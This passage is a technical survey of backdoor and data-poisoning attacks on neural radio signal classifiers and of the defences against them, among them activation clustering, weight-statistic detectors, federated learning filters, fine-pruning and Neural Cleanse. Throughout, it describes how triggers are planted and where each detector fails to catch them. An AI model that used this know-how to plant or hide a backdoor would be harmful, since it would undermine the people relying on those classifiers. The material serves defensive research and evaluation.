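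Extreme values affect the median much less than they affect the mean. For example, the values 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 30 have a median of 5 and an MAD of 2, so the value 30 has an index of 8.4. It is only 2.4 standard deviations from the mean, because it raises both the mean and the standard deviation.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu applied this method to the last hidden layer of their backdoored classifier at an SNR of 10 dB. With 48 poisoned recordings per label, they found no statistically significant difference between the results for clean and poisoned signals. With 480, the difference was clearer. They describe this range as 6% to 60% poisoning, which fits 800 training recordings per modulation. An attacker would not need 480, since 100 were enough for the rotation attack.

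The threshold also produces many false alarms. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu take an index above 2 to mean that a value has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier. But in a normal distribution, about 4.6% of ordinary values have an index above 2. Among 800 clean recordings, that would be about 36 false alarms, nearly as many as the 48 poisoned recordings the method is supposed to find.

Heavy poisoning creates a different problem because the poisoned values themselves widen the spread. Suppose 480 poisoned recordings join 800 clean ones in the target class, and their values all lie far above the clean ones. The median and the MAD both increase, so a poisoned value must lie almost 6 clean standard deviations from the clean centre before the rule flags it, compared with 2 without poison. A large MAD may be a sign that something is wrong with a class, but it does not identify the recordings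 responsible.

### Activation clustering

Activation clustering looks for a group of similar recordings instead of isolated outliers. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reason that a backdoored network recognizes ordinary members of the target class by their normal features, but assigns poisoned samples to that class because of the trigger together with features of their original class. Activations in the last hidden layer should therefore differ between the two groups.

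The defender trains the network on the suspect data, runs every training sample through it and saves the activations of the last hidden layer. The defender then groups the samples by label and handles each class separately. The activations are reduced to about ten numbers per sample, because distances become less informative in hundreds of dimensions. Chen and colleagues do this with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for combinations of the activations that vary as independently as possible.

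Next, k-means clustering splits each class in two. It starts with two centres, then repeatedly assigns each sample to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the average of its samples until the groups stop changing. The method always returns two groups, even if the class contains no poison, so the defender still has to judge whether the split separates poisoned samples from clean ones. Chen and colleagues suggest three ways to do this.

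One way to check a suspect group of training samples is to retrain the network without the group and then use it to classify them. If the network gives l samples their original label and p samples the most common other label, the score is l/p. A score below 1 suggests that the group is poisoned. For example, if the network classifies 5 of 100 removed recordings labelled 8PSK as 8PSK and 90 as QAM16, the score is 5/90, or about 0.06.

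A much cheaper test compares the sizes of the groups, since a clean class tends to split roughly in half and poison usually forms a clear minority. The silhouette score instead measures how well separated the groups are. For each sample, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the members of the other group. The silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

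averaged over all samples. A value near 0 means that the groups run into each other, and a value near 1 means that they lie far apart.

Chen and colleagues ran the tests on a clean and a poisoned version of each of ten classes of digits, traffic signs and film reviews. The table shows the range of results.

| Test | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Score after retraining | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315.5 |
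| Share of samples in the smaller group | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Retraining was by far the clearest test. The size ranges almost touch, and the silhouette ranges overlap. Clustering the network's activations sorted clean from poisoned digits with 99.97% accuracy when 10% of the data was poisoned, while clustering the raw pictures reached only 58.6%.

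On radio data, retraining would probably separate clean groups from poisoned ones less clearly. The retrained network might classify almost half of a clean group of noisy QAM16 recordings as QAM16 and the rest as QAM64, giving a score close to 1. Poisoned recordings with correct labels could also look clean. For example, a network retrained without Huang and colleagues' altered BPSK recordings might still classify them as BPSK.

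### Two tests on radio signals

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu were the first of the two groups to examine radio activations this way, but they replaced both ICA and k-means. They reduced the activations to two or three dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbours together. It first turns distances between the original activations x into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ over k ≠ i of exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²).

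A nearby sample j gets a high probability and a distant one gets almost none. The width σᵢ depends on a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours taken into account. The method averages each pair's probabilities in both directions to get pᵢⱼ. In the reduced space, where sample i has position zᵢ, it defines corresponding probabilities qᵢⱼ proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²). It then moves the points to minimise Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ), a sum that heavily penalises placing close neighbours far apart.

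With 80 poisoned recordings, the clean and poisoned points formed visibly separate groups. A support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest possible margin, separated them with more than 98% accuracy at a perplexity of 30. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu conclude that clustering can detect the attack even when only a few recordings are poisoned.

This overstates what they tested. They trained the support vector machine on examples labelled as clean or poisoned, and a defender who had those labels would not need a detector. They also tuned its settings and tried perplexities from 5 to 50. Without labels, a defender would not know which of the resulting maps to trust. The accuracy figure may also make the method look better than it is. If the test data contained 80 poisoned recordings for every 800 clean ones, labelling every recording clean would be 91% accurate. The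 experiment does show that the last hidden layer contains enough information to identify the rotated signals, even though the MAD test failed to do so with 48 poisoned recordings.

Huang and colleagues stayed closer to the original method and needed no labels for the poison. They applied ICA and k-means to their hidden backdoor, where 100 of the 250 recordings labelled BPSK were poisoned. At an SNR of 18 dB, the 8PSK activations formed one group and the BPSK activations formed two. Over 20 runs at different SNRs, detection succeeded more often with longer bursts and depended little on SNR. The attack usually needed a burst of more than 25 values to work reliably, so an attacker could not easily avoid detection by shortening the burst.

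These results are encouraging for a poison that cumulants would miss, but the target class was 40% poisoned, and Huang and colleagues did not report how detection changed at lower levels. They call a class suspicious if its samples fall into two clusters, but k-means with k = 2 always produces two. They give neither a threshold for deciding when the split is real nor a false-alarm rate. Cluster sizes would not distinguish the poisoned class from a clean one, because a 60/40 split is well within the range that Chen and colleagues saw in clean classes. Clustering failed on another kind of radio trigger, the amplifier distortion tested by Salmi and Bogucka, where the silhouette score was only about 0.07.

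### False alarms in clean classes

The activations for a radio class may split into separate groups even when the class is clean. Each class in RadioML 2016.10a mixes twenty SNR levels, and the activations for a recording that is mostly noise probably differ greatly from those for a clear one. If the network separated the six lowest SNR levels from the other fourteen, the smaller group would contain 30% of the class and would be marked as poison under the common 35% size limit. Differences in channel or receiver could split a class in the same way.

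Clustering each SNR level separately would remove the most predictable cause, but it requires an SNR label or estimate for every recording and makes each group smaller. RadioML 2016.10a is large enough, but a field dataset might have only a few recordings per group. Channel conditions are harder to separate because datasets often do not record them.

Neither radio study measured how often a clean class triggers an alarm, so the available rates come from images. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) trained five networks on clean chest X-rays and five on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, and flagged the smaller group if it contained at most 35% of its class. This test flagged none of the X-rays. It also flagged no photographs for three of the CIFAR-10 networks, but it flagged 3.46% and 3.00% of them for the other two, although the runs differed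 only in random seed.

Tamang has no explanation for this, but in each case one clean class may have split slightly unevenly. The two networks flagged 1,731 and 1,499 pictures, which are 34.6% and 30.0% of a 5,000-picture CIFAR-10 class, just under the limit. If so, these were two false alarms in 50 class checks. At the same rate, checking each of eleven modulations at each of twenty SNR levels would give about nine false alarms on a clean dataset.

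Other work has found the same weakness in very different data. In *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), a study of malware classifiers, the 35% rule would have marked the entire malware class as poisoned, although the attack had poisoned only harmless programs. The silhouette score has the same problem. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found in tests on images that many clean sets scored as high as sets containing backdoor samples, and some scored higher.

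### Too little poison and too much

Any limit on group size also creates blind spots. If a class makes up a fraction q of the dataset and the attacker relabels a further fraction p of the dataset into it, the poisoned share of the class becomes

p / (q + p).

CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so when 10% of the dataset is poisoned, half of the target class is poisoned. At that rate, Tamang's detector flagged nothing in any of five runs, while the backdoor succeeded 97.2% of the time. With eleven equal classes, as in RadioML, the poisoned share of the target class exceeds 35% once the attacker relabels about 4.9% of the dataset. Huang and colleagues' 40% would also exceed the 35% limit, so this rule would not have flagged their poisoned class even if k-means had separated the poisoned samples perfectly.

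Tamang combined clustering with spectral signatures, another check on the activations. This method finds the direction v in which the activations of a class vary most and gives each sample the score

s = ((activation − class average) · v)².

Poisoned samples should score highly if they lie far from the average. When 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, the method ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.934, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 10%, the AUROC fell to 0.545, which Tamang also leaves unexplained. One likely reason is that half of the target class was poisoned. The average then lies halfway between the clean and poisoned groups, so both are equally far from it. They lie in opposite directions, but squaring removes that difference. Combining the detectors did not help, because both failed on the same data.

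Very light poisoning is also hard to detect, because k-means tends to split a large group rather than isolate a small one. In *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (2022), activation clustering found more than 90% of poisoned images at poisoning levels between 10% and 33%, but none at 2%, where the backdoor still succeeded every time. Even at higher levels, subtle triggers can leave clean and poisoned activations mixed together, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports for a single altered pixel in CIFAR-10.

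Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, averaged results over many poisoning levels and found no size limit that worked for all of them. They replaced k-means with DBSCAN, which treats each dense region as a cluster and so can return one cluster or many, of any size. To test how each cluster affects the network's decisions, they subtracted the average features of known clean samples of the suspect class from the cluster's average features, then added the difference to the features of clean samples from other classes. If the network then assigns most of these samples to the suspect class, the cluster probably contains a trigger.

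On handwritten digits, with a small patch as the trigger and falsely labelled poison, this test found 98.3% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the clean samples in the poisoned class. It also worked well on correctly labelled poison. The test seems suited to radio because a cluster caused by SNR or channel conditions does not necessarily push other signals into its class. But if the network tends to assign pure noise to one modulation, a harmless cluster of noisy recordings in that class could still fail the test. The defender also needs some trusted signals from every class, and no published radio experiment seems to have tried the test.

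The cumulant check could help a defender decide whether to remove a flagged cluster. A single recording has too few symbols for a precise estimate, but averaging C42 over a cluster of 100 recordings would reduce the random error about tenfold. After correction for noise, a clean 8PSK cluster should average about −1 and a cluster of rotated QAM16 about −0.68. The average would also identify the true modulation, so the defender could correct the labels instead of discarding the recordings. Chen and colleagues repaired a network trained on poisoned digits by correcting the labels, which took 14 epochs, compared with 80 for retraining from scratch. Combining clustering with the cumulant check would not expose the hidden backdoor, because its recordings really are BPSK. The defender would have to remove the whole cluster and risk losing clean recordings, perhaps including those the network needs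 to learn to handle noise.

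## Inspecting and monitoring the model's parameters

Users who download a trained classifier rarely receive its training data, so they usually cannot check the labels or cluster the training signals' activations. They can still inspect the parameters, where a backdoor learned from poisoned data has to be stored.

Two networks trained on the same clean signals from different random starting values can be equally accurate but have very different weights, so a defender cannot judge a suspect model's weights in isolation. The defender needs to compare them with a reference, such as an earlier version of the model that the defender trusts, a collection of models known to be clean or backdoored, or the parameters that other devices produced while training the same model.

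### What hashes and signatures can show

The strictest check is whether a model's parameters exactly match the original. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one weight changes the string completely. If a publisher posts a model's hash, users can check whether their own copy has the same hash. A digital signature also shows where the model came from. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

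These checks catch changes made after the publisher computed the hash. For example, an attacker could download a classifier, train it further to plant a backdoor and upload the result under a similar name. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe this threat in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA. The altered file has a different hash, but a user will notice only if they got the original hash from a trusted source rather than from the attacker's page.

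Neither check reveals the effects of poisoned training data. If that data contained rotated QAM16 signals labelled 8PSK, the backdoor was already in the weights when the publisher computed the hash, so every exact copy contains the backdoor and passes the check. An honest publisher can sign such a model without knowing about the backdoor. Hashing the dataset has the same limitation, because it shows only that nobody has changed the data since the hash was computed.

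Hashes also cannot help a defender judge a legitimate update, because any further training changes the weights and therefore the hash. The defender has to inspect the weights themselves or examine how the model's behaviour has changed.

### Statistics of a finished model's weights

Much of the evidence on weight inspection comes from TrojAI, which began in 2019 and asked research teams to detect backdoors in finished models. For each round of tests, the organisers trained many models with and without backdoors. They released some of these with labels so the teams could develop detectors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology then ran the detectors on models the teams had not seen.

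One team's detector starts by summarising the weights. For each layer, and for separate channels within a layer, it computes simple statistics such as the smallest and largest weights, the mean, the median and the spread. It also arranges the weights as a matrix and computes its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies inputs in different directions. One useful summary of these is the stable rank,

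(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

Ten equal singular values give a stable rank of 10, while one very large value among small ones gives a stable rank close to 1. A backdoor that made a layer respond unusually strongly to one pattern could raise the layer's largest singular value and so lower its stable rank.

The defender then trains a conventional classifier, such as a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the statistics of the labelled models. To check a new model, the detector computes the same statistics and estimates the probability of a backdoor. It does not run the model, so the defender doesn't need clean signals or a guess at the trigger.

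The table shows Reese and colleagues' results for seven rounds, none of which used radio signals. The AUC, called the AUROC in the previous section, is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Cross-entropy measures how good the estimated probabilities are, and lower is better. The times cover all the models in a round.

| Round and task | AUC | Cross-entropy | Total time |
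|---|---|---|---|
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| 13, object detection in images | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| 15, language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

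The detector was very good in five rounds and mediocre in two. The three malware rounds show that a good score on one set of models does not guarantee a good score on another set for the same general task. The cross-entropy of 0.97 in round 18 is worse than the score of about 0.69 that a detector would get by answering 50% for every model. Reese and colleagues explain that the detector was occasionally very confident and wrong.

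Even a detector with a high AUC can produce many false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If one downloaded model in a hundred has a backdoor, only about 15% of the flagged models will have one. A flag would then justify further tests, but not discarding the model.

Detection also became less accurate as the models grew, with the dataset and trigger held fixed. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many slight changes, whereas a small one needs larger changes to individual weights. They caution that other factors may contribute. For instance, larger models produce more statistics, so the detector needs more labelled models to learn which statistics matter.

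Task difficulty may have a similar effect. An attacker can hide a backdoor among weights that matter little to ordinary classification, but a network that needs nearly all its capacity for that task has few such weights. By this reasoning, a backdoor should be easier to find in a small network that distinguishes 24 modulations than in a deep one that distinguishes only QAM16 from 8PSK.

### Reordered neurons and reference models

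Comparing networks weight by weight is unreliable because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. An attacker could shuffle the neurons deliberately, and separately trained networks will have them in different orders anyway.

Many summary statistics avoid this problem. The largest weight in a layer stays the same however the neurons are arranged, and so do the singular values. Another TrojAI team worked out more generally which functions of a list of values ignore its order. Up to second order, any such function has the form

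f(x) = a + b Σxᵢ + c Σxᵢ² + d (Σxᵢ)².

This second-order expression has only four coefficients, however long the list is. A general second-order expression in 256 values, one for each neuron in VT-CNN2's fully connected layer, would have 65,793 coefficients if counted the same way. Having fewer coefficients makes the expression easier to learn from a limited set of example models. The team used the same principle to build neural networks that take whole weight matrices as input and ignore the order of the neurons.

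*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a simpler approach, tested on TrojAI models and on those from a 2022 competition. It treats all of a model's weights as one long list θ and computes a score of the form

score = v · (θ − θ₀) + b,

where θ₀ holds the weights of a reference model, and v and b come from training on labelled examples. The method first normalises the weights, which worked particularly well in combination with subtracting the reference model. To deal with reordered neurons, it sorts the weights.

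Subtracting a reference model's weights helps most when the suspect model began as a copy of the reference. Further training usually leaves most weights close to where they started, so the difference mainly shows what the new data changed. Models trained from scratch have no such common starting point, which Reese and colleagues say made them considerably harder to check by weight analysis. TrojAI used these models whenever possible to make its tests more demanding.

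In RF fingerprinting, users often adapt a pre-trained model to their own devices. A trusted copy of the pre-trained model would be a good reference for inspecting the adapted model's parameters, unless the pre-trained model already contains the backdoor, as in the attack on pre-trained fingerprinting models described earlier. In that case, subtracting the reference's parameters from the adapted model's could remove the evidence the defender is looking for.

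No published test of these weight-based detectors on radio classifiers seems to exist, although one may have been missed. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu examined their backdoored classifier's activations rather than its weights. Encouragingly, many radio networks are small. VT-CNN2, for example, has between two and three million parameters, so a defender could feasibly train hundreds of clean and backdoored versions.

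Choosing those examples would be harder. A detector trained only on phase-rotation backdoors might miss one that responds to amplifier distortion. It could also learn irrelevant differences if, say, the clean and backdoored examples used different mixtures of SNRs. Reese and colleagues found that methods developed for one kind of data often failed on another and took significant work to adapt, so the TrojAI scores don't show how well a detector would work for radio.

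### Comparing a model with its previous version

Owners of a radio classifier may retrain it as new signals arrive, and some of the new recordings may be poisoned. If they trust the previous version, they can check whether the update changed the model more than clean data normally would. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents a method for this check, called MIST. "Regression" in the title refers to software regression testing, which checks that an update has not introduced a fault.

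MIST compares how the network responds to clean inputs, rather than comparing its weights. It uses the values that neurons in the last convolutional layer compute before applying their non-linear function. For each class, MIST collects these values for the test inputs that the model assigns to that class, scales them to lie between −1 and 1, and makes a histogram of them. Pasini and colleagues call this histogram a spectrum, but it is unrelated to the frequency spectrum of a radio signal. The histogram does not depend on the order of the neurons.

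The method first estimates how much a clean update changes these histograms. It splits the original, trusted training set into two halves, trains a new model on one half and fine-tunes it on the other. For each class, it then measures the distance between the histograms before and after fine-tuning. Pasini and colleagues repeat this with 15 different splits and compute the average change for each class, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the changes vary and which classes tend to change together.

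When a real update arrives, the program measures its changes in the same way, puts them in a list x and computes

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

D² gives more weight to changes that clean updates rarely produce. If the distances from clean updates follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per class. The method flags an update when D² exceeds the value that 99.9% of clean updates should stay below. With eleven modulation classes, this limit would be about 31.3.

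With only fifteen examples, the ordinary estimate of the covariance matrix would have no inverse for the traffic-sign dataset in the experiments, which has 43 classes. MIST therefore uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard technique that pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix. The reliability of the nominal 0.1% false-alarm rate depends on how accurate these approximations are.

Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on four image datasets, using ResNet-18 networks and eight kinds of backdoor. It detected 286 of 320 backdoored models and flagged none of the 40 clean ones, though a true false-alarm rate of several per cent could easily produce no alarms in so small a sample. Three methods that try to reconstruct the trigger had average accuracies between 64% and 75%, compared with 95% for MIST, but they did not have access to a trusted earlier version of the model.

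MIST was weakest against a faint sinusoidal pattern spread across the whole picture, where it caught 30 of 40 models. Of the eight image triggers, this one is perhaps the most like a weak waveform added to a radio signal. The attacks used their default settings, so MIST was not tested against an attacker who adjusts the poison to limit the change in the histograms.

False alarms became more common as the model moved away from its starting point. Pasini and colleagues added another clean update before the test without recalculating the normal range of change. MIST then flagged one or two of every ten clean models, depending on the dataset, and its average accuracy fell to 89%. Recalculating the range when new trusted data becomes available should help, but requires repeating the 15 training runs.

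For a radio classifier, the simulated updates would need to resemble the real ones. MIST relies on old and new data coming from the same distribution, but a new antenna or a busier location can change the signals considerably without any poisoning. Splitting one dataset in half would not reproduce such changes, so a harmless update might look suspicious. A defender could simulate updates with trusted recordings from several receivers and at different SNRs, but this is untested because all the experiments used images.

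### Poisoning a classifier that several devices train

In each round of federated learning, the devices train the current shared model on their own signals, and the server combines the parameters they return:

w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ,

where wₖ holds the parameters from device k, nₖ is its number of training signals and n is the total for all devices. With ten devices of equal size, each contributes a tenth of the result.

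The server cannot inspect the signals, so a dishonest device can train on poisoned data. *How Potent are Evasion Attacks for Poisoning Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers?* (Wang, Sahay and Brinton, 2023) studies devices that add adversarial perturbations to their own training signals but keep the correct labels. This is close to adversarial training, which can lower accuracy on clean signals, as the earlier comparisons showed. The attack uses perturbations strong enough to make that loss severe. It reduces the shared model's accuracy in general and does not plant a trigger.

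The experiments used ten devices and a small version of VT-CNN2, with signals of ten modulations at an SNR of 10 dB. Wang and colleagues say the signals came from RadioML 2016.10a, but they used 60,000, six times as many as that dataset holds for ten modulations at one SNR. They may have used a larger version of the dataset.

When every device had a similar mixture of modulations, one dishonest device lowered the shared model's accuracy by 11 percentage points, and three lowered it by more than 31. Random noise of the same power on three devices lowered accuracy by only about 14 points, and false labels on their signals lowered it by about 5. The adversarial attack did less damage, just over 17 points, when each device had signals from only three modulations, because the dishonest devices could then affect only the modulations they had. The attack was also weaker in larger networks. Four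 dishonest devices lowered accuracy by over 30 points in a network of ten but by only 10 points in a network of 25.

Wang and colleagues' perturbations have a PNR of 8.1 dB, so they are about 6.5 times as powerful as the noise, and they have 65% of the signal's power. Wang and colleagues call them imperceptible because they look like noise in a plot of the signal, but Zhang and colleagues set the limit for an imperceptible perturbation at 0 dB. At 8.1 dB, some perturbed signals probably no longer match their labels. Still, the server doesn't see the signals, so a dishonest device has little reason to keep the perturbation weak unless the server asks to inspect samples.

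### Checking the devices' models at the server

A server can make the combined model less sensitive to extreme parameter values. One common method takes the median of each parameter across devices, and another discards the largest and smallest values before averaging. If five devices send 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.90 for the same weight, the ordinary average is 0.27, while both methods give 0.12.

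Defenses that measure how far each device's parameters lie from the average work best when honest devices send similar parameters. Radio receivers often differ in their noise levels and in the modulations they receive, so an honest device in an unusual location may look more suspicious than a dishonest one. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers*, Wang, Sahay and colleagues (2023) propose USD-FL, which checks what each model can do instead of how far its parameters lie from the average.

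The server keeps 5,000 clean, labelled signals and trains the first shared model on them. In every later round, it tests each returned model on the same signals. If the current shared model has accuracy ξ on these signals, the server leaves out any device whose model scores below

ξ − γ,

where γ is a margin for honest variation. Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.2ξ when the devices had similar data and 0.4ξ when they did not. For a shared model with 60% accuracy, the cut-off would be 48% in the former case and 36% in the latter. The server averages the remaining models and sends the result to every device, including those it left out, so an honest device can take part again in the next round.

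The table compares the three defences against the adversarial attack at a PNR of 8.1 dB. These experiments used the full-sized VT-CNN2. Without an attack, the shared model reached 63% accuracy when the devices had similar data and 49% when each had only three modulations.

| Dishonest devices | Data on the devices | Median | Trimmed average | USD-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Similar | 50.6% | 54.8% | 62.0% |
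| 20% | Similar | 43.6% | 38.6% | 61.6% |
| 30% | Similar | 37.1% | 28.1% | 60.4% |
| 40% | Similar | 28.2% | 27.4% | 59.9% |
| 10% | Three modulations each | 22.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| 20% | Three modulations each | 20.6% | 31.8% | 39.2% |
| 30% | Three modulations each | 19.4% | 30.1% | 35.2% |
| 40% | Three modulations each | 17.6% | 22.1% | 39.6% |

USD-FL was the most accurate in every case and almost cancelled the attack when the devices had similar data. It was also more than ten times as fast per round as either alternative. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trimmed average, which discarded only one value at each end and so could not have removed all the dishonest devices when there were three or four among the ten.

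With different modulations on each device, USD-FL lost 5 to 14 points compared with training without an attack. Leaving out a device also removes its signals, which may include modulations that few others have. When 10% or 20% of the devices were dishonest, USD-FL wrongly excluded honest contributions about as often as the other methods, or more often. Accuracy was higher with 40% dishonest devices than with 30%, but this is probably chance, since each figure averages only three simulations. Wang and colleagues prove that the method converges, but their proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, and the loss of a deep network is not strongly convex.

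The method has a more basic limitation against backdoors because the server tests only clean accuracy, which a backdoor barely changes. A backdoored model would normally stay within the margin and pass. USD-FL resisted ordinary label flipping and random noise, but Wang and colleagues did not test it against triggers, so their results support it only as a defence against general poisoning.

Averaging should weaken a backdoor that only one device has learned, because the other devices keep training on clean signals. A dishonest device could compensate by scaling up its parameters before sending them. Large parameters are easier to notice, so the median and the trimmed average might be more useful against a scaled backdoor than against the adversarial attack. Neither radio study tested this, because both left the parameters unscaled.

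### Removing neurons that clean signals do not use

A defender who suspects a backdoor but cannot replace the model can try to remove the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) relies on backdoor neurons being almost inactive on clean inputs. The later adversarial neuron pruning does too, but *Fine-Pruning* looks for these neurons more directly. The defender runs clean data through the network, measures each neuron's average activation and removes the least active neurons.

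Removing neurons can reduce clean accuracy, so the defender then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data. Fine-tuning also helps against an attacker who expects pruning and places the backdoor in neurons that ordinary classification needs. Pruning leaves these neurons in place, but fine-tuning can change their weights. In tests on traffic sign images, this combination, called fine-pruning, lowered the success rate of an untargeted attack from 99% to 29%. Against an attacker who anticipated pruning, the rate fell from 90% to 37%.

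Fine-tuning is riskier in federated learning because malicious devices also take part in it. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) found that fine-tuning after pruning raised the attack success rate again, and added a final step that adjusts unusually large or small weights. On handwritten digits, pruning and weight adjustment without fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 8.4% and clean accuracy from 98.3% to 94.4%. With fine-tuning between the two steps, the attack success rate fell to 4.7% and clean accuracy only to 96.9%.

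TrojAI combines both effects in a single score, called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before),

where ASR is the attack success rate. A perfect repair scores 1, and a repair that leaves the backdoor untouched scores 0. By this measure, fine-tuning raised the digit result from 0.88 to 0.94.

Fine-pruning has been tested directly on radio signals, with much less encouraging results. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks on Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting*, trained networks to identify Wi-Fi and LoRa transmitters, with triggers in 10% of the training signals. One trigger conspicuously changed the first eight I/Q samples. Another was much weaker and imitated features of the target device in a part of the signal that the classifier relies on. The defender removed half of the neurons considered for pruning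 and fine-tuned the network on clean signals amounting to 30% of the training set. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was either the original one or five times as high.

The next table gives the attack success rates for a convolutional network on three Wi-Fi datasets.

| Dataset and trigger | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-pruning, original rate | Fine-pruning, five times the rate |
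|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE, conspicuous | 97.1% | 96.6% | 95.8% | 50.7% |
| ORACLE, imitating the target | 97.9% | 97.6% | 96.8% | 63.8% |
| WiSig, conspicuous | 97.8% | 97.2% | 95.2% | 3.3% |
| WiSig, imitating the target | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.3% | 70.7% |
| CORES, conspicuous | 99.9% | 94.1% | 73.4% | 3.6% |
| CORES, imitating the target | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 47.1% |

Pruning alone did almost nothing against the backdoor, which suggests that the backdoor did not depend on neurons that clean signals leave inactive. This is especially plausible for the trigger that imitates the target device, because genuine signals from that device probably activate the same neurons. Pruning was more effective against a random-noise trigger in a recurrent network, which processes the samples in order, but that attack was often weak even before pruning.

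Fine-tuning at the original learning rate also did little in most cases. The higher rate removed some backdoors almost completely, but the trigger that imitated the target still succeeded between 8% and 71% of the time across the Wi-Fi datasets and network types. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger steps help the network move away from the solution it had reached. Larger steps could also damage what the network had learned about clean signals, but the Wi-Fi results do not include clean accuracy after the defence. The fidelity score is therefore unknown, though for the imitating trigger on WiSig it could not exceed about 0.28 unless fine-tuning improved clean accuracy.

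The defence also needed a lot of trusted data. For ORACLE, 30% of the training set could be more than 30,000 recordings, depending on how Zhao and colleagues divided the data. A defender with that many clean signals might do better to train a new classifier on them. It would not inherit the backdoor, though it would be less accurate if the dataset were too small.

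## Testing a model for hidden triggers

A defender can also look for a backdoor by altering signals and recording how the model responds. Most radio experiments of this kind use two methods from image classification, neither of which needs the training data. Neural Cleanse searches a trained model for possible triggers, while STRIP checks each incoming signal during use.

### Searching for a trigger with Neural Cleanse

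*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut into the target class. In an untampered network, a single change that sends every input to one class has to outweigh the features of all the other classes. In a backdoored network, a much smaller change should be enough to send every input to the target class.

In its standard form, the method looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m for each class t. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each position in the input, and the altered input is

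x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

A mask value of 0 keeps the original input value and a mask value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. Using n clean signals, the program minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ′), t) + λ Σ m.

The first term is small when the network assigns the altered signals to class t. The second adds up the mask values, and λ sets how strongly the search favours a small mask. The defender needs the clean signals and access to the network's gradients.

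The program then compares the trigger mask sizes across classes, using the anomaly index based on the median absolute deviation (MAD). For example, if a classifier distinguishes eleven modulations, the search might find masks of size 30, 34, 36, 38, 40, 42, 44, 46, 50 and 54 for ten of them and 12 for the last. The median is 40 and the MAD is 6. The index divides each distance from the median by 1.4826 × 6, or about 8.9. The class at 12 scores 28/8.9, about 3.1, above the usual threshold of 2. Only unusually small masks are suspicious, because a backdoor makes its target class easier to reach.

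If the smallest trigger had a size of 23 instead of 12, its class would score only 1.9 and pass, even though every other class needs a trigger of at least 30. False alarms are also likely. If trigger sizes in clean models were normally distributed, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling far enough below the median to be flagged, so about one in five clean eleven-class models would have at least one flagged class.

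The test cannot work with two classes. Both trigger sizes are then equally far from their median, so both get a score of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of them is. Neural Cleanse therefore could not have flagged the two-modulation networks in the phase-rotation and hidden-backdoor experiments.

I/Q samples create a further problem because they have no fixed range. A mask value of 0.01 with a pattern value of 5 adds 0.05 to a sample, and so does a mask value of 0.001 with a pattern value of 50. The search could therefore make every mask tiny by making the pattern huge. A defender has to limit the pattern's values or measure the trigger by its power rather than by the size of its mask.

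### Mixing signals with STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks individual inputs rather than the whole model. The defender mixes a suspect input with several clean ones and classifies each mixture. If the input is ordinary, the predicted class should vary with the clean input used. If it contains a trigger that survives the mixing, the network should keep predicting the target class.

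The method measures uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

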